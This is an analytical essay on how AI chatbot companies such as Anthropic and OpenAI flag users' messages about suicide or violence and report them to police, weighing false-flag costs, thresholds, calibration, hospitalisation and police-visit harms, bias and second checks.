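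### Anthropic's rules on telling the police

Anthropic has published two rules, with different standards, for giving users' data to the police. Its policy on government requests, which applies when the police ask first, normally requires valid legal process, such as a warrant. It makes an exception if Anthropic believes that an emergency "may result in imminent physical harm or death" and that quick disclosure may avert it.

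The privacy policy also covers reports that Anthropic makes on its own initiative. Constantin quotes the version in force since 10 September 2026, which allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm doesn't have to be imminent. An older version required Anthropic to determine that disclosure was necessary to protect someone's health and safety, or for certain other purposes such as preventing fraud.

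Neither current rule sets a numerical threshold or lists the signs reviewers should look for. A threshold such as "a 5% chance of an attack" would be hard to apply, since nobody has calibrated probabilities for attacks. Anthropic could still explain whether reviewers look for a target, a weapon or a date, and whether they read earlier conversations. OpenAI has at least described its stages of review.

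Anthropic's statistics don't show how often it reports threats of violence to police. The company received no emergency requests from governments between July and December 2025, but that figure would not include reports it made on its own initiative. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, counts 11.4 million banned accounts and 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, but gives no number for threats reported to police.

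It also reports 398,000 appeals against bans, of which about 42,000 succeeded. Most banned users never appealed, and the bans covered every kind of violation, so this 11% success rate does not mean that 11% of all bans were wrong. But the company evidently can record its mistakes, and it could publish similar figures for its reports to police. There may soon be enough of those reports to count, as Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, describes the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August.

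### Was Anthropic right to report her?

The case for reporting is strong. She named a target, gave a time and mentioned a weapon, so her messages would probably have met even the stricter criteria that OpenAI used before Tumbler Ridge. The police could also check whether she had a gun, and waiting for better evidence could have led to deaths.

On the other hand, Anthropic judged her by its own standard, and no outsider reviewed the decision before deputies came to her door. News of the arrest could also drive people with violent thoughts away from chatbots that companies monitor. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) sees a tension between privacy and preventing violence, and notes that people have many other chatbots to choose from.

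The evidence was stronger in another Florida case. OpenAI gave federal agents two months of a man's chats about his former girlfriend, according to The Daily Wire. A sheriff's deputy who read the messages saw "rehearsal and planning" in them, and the man was also allegedly harassing the woman outside the chat. Investigators could compare his writing with what she had experienced, while the two messages about the sheriff's office offer much less to compare.

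On the published facts, Anthropic's report seems justified, mainly because of the gun. The felony charge is harder to defend. Deputies could have visited the woman, asked about the gun and arranged a mental health assessment, and treated the diary entry as a crime only if they found signs of preparation. They were also investigating a threat against their own office, and a different police force might have found it easier to consider that she was only venting.

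## What a false flag costs and where to set the threshold

The Florida woman's messages to Claude led to a felony charge. If she had written about suicide instead, Claude might have shown her a helpline banner, and a mistaken flag would have done her almost no harm. The next table compares the deployed systems by what their flags are meant to detect, who reads them, what happens next and how many are known to be false.

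| System | Target of detection | Who reads the flag | Response | Known share of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar (2014) | What the tweet says | Followers who signed up | Email with advice on offering support | Not published |
| Facebook and Instagram posts | Author's present state | Meta's staff | Helpline numbers, sometimes a police visit | Not published |
| Meta AI parent alerts | Teenager's present state | Meta's staff, then a parent | Message to the parent | Not published |
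| Gaggle | What the text says, or the student's present state in urgent cases | Gaggle's reviewers, then school staff | Talk with the student, call to parents, sometimes police | Not published by Gaggle; officials in Lawrence considered almost two-thirds nonissues |
| REACH VET (original model) | Future death by suicide | A coordinator, then a clinician | Review of care and a phone call | 99.9% for suicide within 30 days; 95% for suicide or an attempt |
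| ChatGPT, self-harm | User's present state | Often nobody; reviewers and a parent for some teenagers | Safer reply, helpline, parent alert | Not published |
| ChatGPT, violence | Future act | Trained reviewers, then police | Ban, sometimes a police referral | Not published |
| Claude, self-harm | What the text says | The user | Helpline banner | Not published |
| Claude, violence | Future act | Reviewers, then police | Police report | Not published |

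The last row relies on the Florida arrest report, which Anthropic had not confirmed when Tech Times UK covered the case. Only REACH VET, whose flags lead to a phone call, has an error rate based on what later happened to the people it flagged. The companies whose flags can lead to a police visit publish no error rate.

### When acting is worth it

Suppose someone has to decide whether to act on a flag, and the flagged person has a probability p of being at risk. Let B be the benefit of acting if the person is at risk, and C the harm of acting if they are not. On average, acting does p × B of good and (1 − p) × C of harm, so it is worthwhile when

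p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, which allows up to 100 unnecessary interventions for each useful one. If B is only 10 times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, which allows up to ten.

The detector in the original worked example had a PPV of 1.8%. That is high enough to justify asking a gentle question if the question does 100 times as much good for a person at risk as it does harm to someone who isn't. It is far too low to justify a police visit if the visit does only ten times as much good as harm. These ratios are guesses, but they show how the same flag can justify one response and not another.

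B depends on how well the response works as well as on how terrible suicide is, so it can be small. If the response prevents one death for every 100 people at risk, B is about a hundredth of the value of preventing a death. If it does nothing, B is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. If it harms even the people who are at risk, no probability is high enough to justify a flag.

The probability must also match the risk that the response addresses. Regular phone calls can help someone whose risk lasts for months, whereas a police visit mainly helps someone who is about to act. Among the 5% of psychiatric discharges that Yang and colleagues' model ranked riskiest, 1.6% were followed by suicide within 180 days, but only 0.2% within seven days. The 180-day risk would justify phone calls at a 1% threshold, but the seven-day risk is far below the 9% threshold for a police visit.

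Researchers have tested a 1% threshold on OxMIS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with severe mental illness. In *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*, 4,244 of 16,387 people scored above 1%, including 77 of the 139 who died by suicide, so the PPV was about 2%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a modelling study in which using this threshold to target extra care in England saved money and slightly improved health. The tool's developers warn that a "high risk" label could lead to unnecessary hospital admissions, and their online calculator no longer uses such categories.

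### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

A threshold of 9% is useful only if about 9% of the writers who get that score are at risk. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases gives someone a score of 0.09. If only 1% of writers are at risk, that person's actual probability is about 0.1%, and a user who took the score literally would call the police at a risk almost a hundred times lower than intended. To act at a true risk of 9%, the user would have to set this detector's cut-off at about 0.91.

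Even an accurate PPV can mislead, because it is an average of the risks among flagged people. If half of them have a 3.2% risk and the other half a 0.4% risk, the PPV is 1.8%. A 1% threshold then justifies contacting only the first half, even though the PPV for the whole group is above 1%.

Health systems often choose a percentile instead, such as the 5% of patients with the highest scores. According to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, health system leaders weigh the PPV against the cost and intensity of the response, and also consider staff capacity and how well the response works. A percentile keeps the workload predictable, but if the suicide rate halves, staff will still call the same number of people, even though those people are at about half the risk.

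### Asking about suicide

Many doctors fear that asking about suicide could put the idea in someone's head. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey in which 23% of 170 German primary-care doctors would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients for this reason. Their review covers 13 papers, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after asking. In the largest trial, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and did not ask another 1,170. Two days later, the students who were asked were, if anything, slightly less distressed than the others.

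Later reviews support this. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier pooled eight studies and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-harm or distress, but called for more trials with a low risk of bias. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues also considered other suicide-related content in research. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, they found possible benefits, which were twice as large for adolescents as for adults.

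The absence of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine, describes a randomised trial that had an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in suicidal thoughts, so it could easily have missed a 10% increase. Still, several studies found that people felt better after being asked about suicide, so there is little reason to expect serious harm.

Repeated questions may affect some people differently. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied 82 people with suicidal thoughts, questioning them four times a day for three weeks. Participants' mood ratings did not worsen over the study, and 69% rated the experience as positive. But 18% said afterwards that the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts, and people with more severe symptoms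 were more likely to report negative effects. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some high-risk participants said such questions intensified or triggered suicidal thoughts. These effects faded within hours, and nobody reported that they led to planning or suicidal behaviour.

A chatbot that asks once because of a false flag is therefore unlikely to do much harm. Asking a grieving user the same question every evening could do more. In these studies, the questions came mostly from researchers or clinicians whom people had agreed to talk to, so the studies are weaker evidence about an unexpected question from software.

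### Involuntary hospitalisation

A flag can end in involuntary hospitalisation, as 72 of Gaggle's alerts did in Polk County, Florida. Whether hospitalisation helps is hard to measure, because doctors admit the patients who seem to be in most danger. Those patients may do worse afterwards than patients who weren't admitted, even if the hospital helped them.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem by studying 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between June 2014 and the end of 2023. At an emergency department, the next available doctor normally takes the most urgent case, so which doctor a patient sees is close to random. Hospitalisation rates vary from 64% for doctors near the bottom of the range to 93% for those near the top, according to the researchers' summary in Liberty Street Economics,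 *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025).

Emanuel and colleagues compared patients who arrived at the same hospital on similar shifts but saw stricter or more lenient doctors. The method, called instrumental variables, in its simplest form is

effect of hospitalisation = difference in outcomes / difference in hospitalisation rates

For example, suppose strict doctors hospitalise 90% of patients and lenient ones 65%, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the strict doctors' patients are 0.25 percentage points more likely to die, hospitalisation raises the risk of death by 0.25 / 0.25, or 1 percentage point, for the patients whose treatment depends on the doctor. The researchers estimate that these judgment-call cases make up about 43% of everyone evaluated.

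| Outcome within three months, judgment-call cases | Baseline risk | Increase from hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Violent crime charge | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points |

So hospitalising 100 of these patients would lead to about one extra death and two to three extra people charged with violent crimes. Hospitalised patients also earned less, and those who had not recently used a homeless shelter became more likely to need one. Hospitalisation did not make patients significantly more likely to take their medication or use outpatient care. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that losing work and housing may explain some of the harm.

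If these estimates are right, B is negative for judgment-call patients, and setting a better threshold for hospitalising them cannot make it positive. The result does not apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise, and hospitalisation may have saved some of their lives. It also does not directly cover the schoolchildren in Polk County, since the study excluded anyone under 18.

The study covers a single county, and other hospitals may do better. The researchers also assume that the emergency doctor affects patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them, which is plausible because different doctors treat them afterwards. In a comment on the summary, a reader objected that some subgroups showed no significant effect, and the researchers replied that these groups were too small to be conclusive.

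The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS, 2025), which employs one of the researchers, accepted that the system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend" and called for new models of care.

A software flag is probably an even weaker reason to hospitalise someone than the reports in this study. Almost half of the referrals came from relatives, friends and similar people, and the county could refuse a report if the caller had not personally seen or heard the worrying behaviour.

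### Police visits

Police can reach someone quickly at night, and some of the wellness checks that Facebook requested very likely saved lives. But police can also hurt the person they came to help. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) describes a two-year investigation that found thousands of incidents in which police used tasers, batons and other non-fatal force on people in crisis. MindSite News' *18 Seconds, 16 Shots* reports that Chicago police used force in mental health crises more than 400 times in 2024.

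*National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) estimates that US police shot and injured 1,769 people a year between 2015 and 2020, 55% of them fatally. Shootings that involved behavioural health needs or a well-being check were among the most likely to be fatal. The odds of death were 46% higher when a dispatcher sent the officers than when the officers started the encounter themselves. A referral from a company would normally lead to a dispatched call.

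None of these figures gives the risk of a single visit, because they leave out the visits that ended peacefully. *Who you gonna call?* (Karystianis, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) reports that police in the Australian state of New South Wales alone respond to a mental health event every nine minutes, or about 58,000 times a year. *Specialized Mental Health Crisis Response Activities Within US Law Enforcement Agencies* cites research in which people showing signs of mental illness were over seven times as likely as others to be killed in police shootings, but they also meet the police more often. For most people flagged by mistake, the main harms of a visit are probably fear, embarrassment and perhaps an unwanted trip to hospital.

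OpenAI plans a milder response. It will end chats that fixate on violence, and any account pause will be temporary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A novelist flagged by mistake would then lose an afternoon's work. But once the chat ends, ChatGPT can no longer calm the user down or clarify what they meant.

Rijo reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from users it classifies as under 18, even if they show no violent intent. This measure does not require a flag for violence. Few teenagers will lose much by it, but it relies on software that estimates users' ages, and OpenAI has not promised to publish that software's error rate.

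### People who stop writing, and reviewers who stop looking

Monitoring can harm people it never flags by making them afraid to confide in anyone. Most of the evidence is indirect. Emanuel and colleagues quote a United Nations expert on the right to health who said that involuntary treatment had made many people "fearful of seeking help within mainstream mental health services". Edwards's estimate that duty-to-warn laws increased homicides also supports this, and a school counsellor in Vancouver said that students find ways around Gaggle once they know it flags them. No one has measured how many people stop writing about suicide because software might read it.

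The threshold rule leaves this cost out, because it considers only one flagged person at a time. For a whole system, the total is

net benefit = (true flags × B) − (false flags × C) − D

where D is the harm from people confiding less. The worked example had 900 true flags and 49,950 false ones. If B is 100 times C, the system does 40,050 C of net good before subtracting D. About 400 people would each have to lose as much as a correctly flagged person gains to cancel that out. If B is only 60 times C, 68 people would be enough. D probably depends on the response too, since news of an arrest is more likely than a helpline banner to scare people into silence.

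False flags can also make reviewers less attentive. Seyedsalehi and Fazel warn that a low PPV could cause "alarm fatigue" in clinics, although they do not measure it. In the worked example, a reviewer would see only one correct flag in about 56.

Lowering the software's threshold could make the whole system catch fewer real cases if the extra false flags tire reviewers. Suppose the software flags 80% of real cases and attentive reviewers recognise 90% of those, so the system catches 72%. A lower threshold raises the software's share to 90% but also sends reviewers many more false flags. If fatigue means they recognise only 70% of the real cases flagged, the system catches 63%.

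### Who gets the false flags

A detector can have a good average error rate and still be wrong much more often about some groups. If its specificity is 95% for most writers but 90% for speakers of a particular dialect, those speakers will get twice as many false flags per person. This could happen if the detector misclassifies their ordinary slang as despair or a threat.

Direct evidence on suicide and violence flags is limited. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) notes that most research on fairness in depression detection has examined sound, alone or combined with other data, and little has examined text alone. The best evidence from a deployed system comes from REACH VET, where Dimambro and colleagues' data suggest that Black patients and women were about half as likely to die by suicide as other patients with the same score. That would mean more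 false flags for these groups, but a flag leads to an offer of care, so the patients who lose out may be those whose risk the model underestimates.

Bias is a particular concern when a flag may lead to police involvement. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave 11 language models pairs of emergency scenarios in English and Mandarin that varied people's religious appearance, gender or race. The models showed bias when it was unclear how serious an incident was, but very little when the details made the priority clear. Religious appearance had the largest effect. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, and racial bias was stronger in English, so testing a model in one language doesn't show that it is fair in another.

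The study did not test suicide detection, but implicit risk is ambiguous almost by definition, so a similar bias seems quite possible there. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, includes a test that removes clues about the author's identity from a post, then creates 18 versions with different combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. If a model's answer changes, the stated identity must have influenced it. The test doesn't vary sexuality, and it would not reveal a bias against dialect because the wording of the post itself stays the same. To test for that, researchers could ask dialect speakers to rewrite the same posts in their own words.

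False flags can harm some students more than others, even when they are equally common for both. In Durham, a Gaggle alert reportedly revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. An alert to parents could do far more harm to that student than to most classmates, whether or not the flag was correct.

Race can also affect what happens after a flag. In Allegheny County, Black adults were the subject of involuntary commitment petitions 2.4 times as often as white adults in 2021, according to PublicSource's *Amanda, I’m so sorry. The cops are here*. That gap doesn't prove bias, since the groups may differ in illness or access to earlier care. But if judgment-call hospitalisations do as much harm as Emanuel and colleagues estimate, Black residents probably bear more than their share of that harm.

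Under the threshold rule, a higher C calls for a higher threshold, but it would be strange to require more evidence before helping a Black teenager than a white one. It is better to start with a response that is safe for both, such as asking how they are.

### What a missed case costs

The threshold rule already accounts for missed cases, because failing to act on someone at risk means losing B. This loss can outweigh many false flags. The next table uses the same 1,000,000 writers, 1,000 of them at risk, and adds up the harm from missed cases and false flags in units of C. The sensitive detector is the one from the worked example. The cautious one has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%.

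| Value of B | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × C | 51,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 × C | 60,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 × C | 150,000 | 405,000 | 1,000,000 |

When B is 10 times C, the cautious detector is barely better than no detector, and the sensitive one does a lot of harm. When B is 1,000 times C, the sensitive detector is clearly best, even though more than 98% of its flags are false. Ross and colleagues' thresholds for phone calls and safety plans imply a ratio of about 1,400 to 1 for preventing suicide deaths.

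A strict threshold misses many people. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* cites meta-analyses showing that assessments had classified nearly half of the patients who later died by suicide as low risk. Spittal and colleagues describe a study of patients in specialist mental health care in which the 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over 90 days. An intervention offered only to that group could not have reached the other 52% of patients who died by suicide.

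For violence, a referral that prevented an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge would save several lives, so the right threshold could be far below 9%. But B has to be multiplied by the chance that the police would stop the attacker. If they would succeed one time in ten, B is a tenth as large.

The people who set thresholds may also give missed cases too much weight, because a missed case can become a scandal while most false flags stay private. In 2012, a man opened fire at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh after staff had considered evaluating him again for involuntary hospitalisation. Emanuel and colleagues believe the shooting affected later decisions in the county, and hospital administrators told them that doctors often feel pressure to hospitalise people. Of the 424 doctors in the study, 46 hospitalised everyone they evaluated, though some may have seen very few patients.

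### Adding a second check

A second check can remove many false flags before anyone takes a serious step. If it is independent of the first, its likelihood ratio multiplies the odds again. In the worked example, a flagged person's odds are 18 to 999. A positive result on a second check with the same sensitivity and specificity raises them to 324 to 999, or a probability of 24.5%, well above the 9% threshold.

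The second check keeps 810 of the 900 true flags and about 2,500 of the 49,950 false ones. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, so 90 more people at risk go without help unless they still get a milder response.

This calculation fails if both checks make the same mistakes, and their agreement may then make a flag look much more reliable than it is. Suppose half of the false flags are on song lyrics, stories and dark jokes that look exactly like real despair to anyone who doesn't know the context. If the second reader sees only the same text, they will keep all 24,975 of these flags. Even if they remove 95% of the other false flags, about 26,200 false flags remain in total and the PPV rises only to 3%.

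Song and colleagues' two-stage detector has this limitation because both stages use the same post. The second stage can correct a small model's mistakes, and the design saves computing power, but neither stage can reveal that the person who wrote the headphones entry has a plane ticket. Reviewers at OpenAI get some new evidence from the rest of the conversation, but all of it comes from the user's activity on ChatGPT.

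A better second check uses a different source of information, and the simplest such check is to ask the person. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* found that a model based on people's written answers tended to miss suicidality, and that adding a direct question about it significantly improved the predictions. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because the therapists who supplied the correct answers had just assessed each person's suicidality.

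A "yes" to that question is much more informative than a "no". In the non-psychiatric groups that McHugh and colleagues pooled, expressing suicidal thoughts had a likelihood ratio of 5.5 for later suicide, and not expressing them had a ratio of about 0.8. If the same ratios applied to the flagged writers, a "yes" would raise the probability from 1.8% to about 9%, and a "no" would lower it only to about 1.4%. A denial is a good reason not to send the police, but it doesn't justify withholding a helpline number or never asking again.

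A friend or relative can know things that neither the text nor the author's answer reveals. A sister who received the headphones might know about the move abroad, or might have been worried for weeks. Asking her without the author's permission has its own downside, and one advantage of letting people choose a trusted contact in advance is that it avoids this.

Extra checks also take time. If someone writes that they will kill themselves tonight, the risk may already be above the threshold for urgent help, and waiting until tomorrow for a second opinion could lose most of the benefit of acting.
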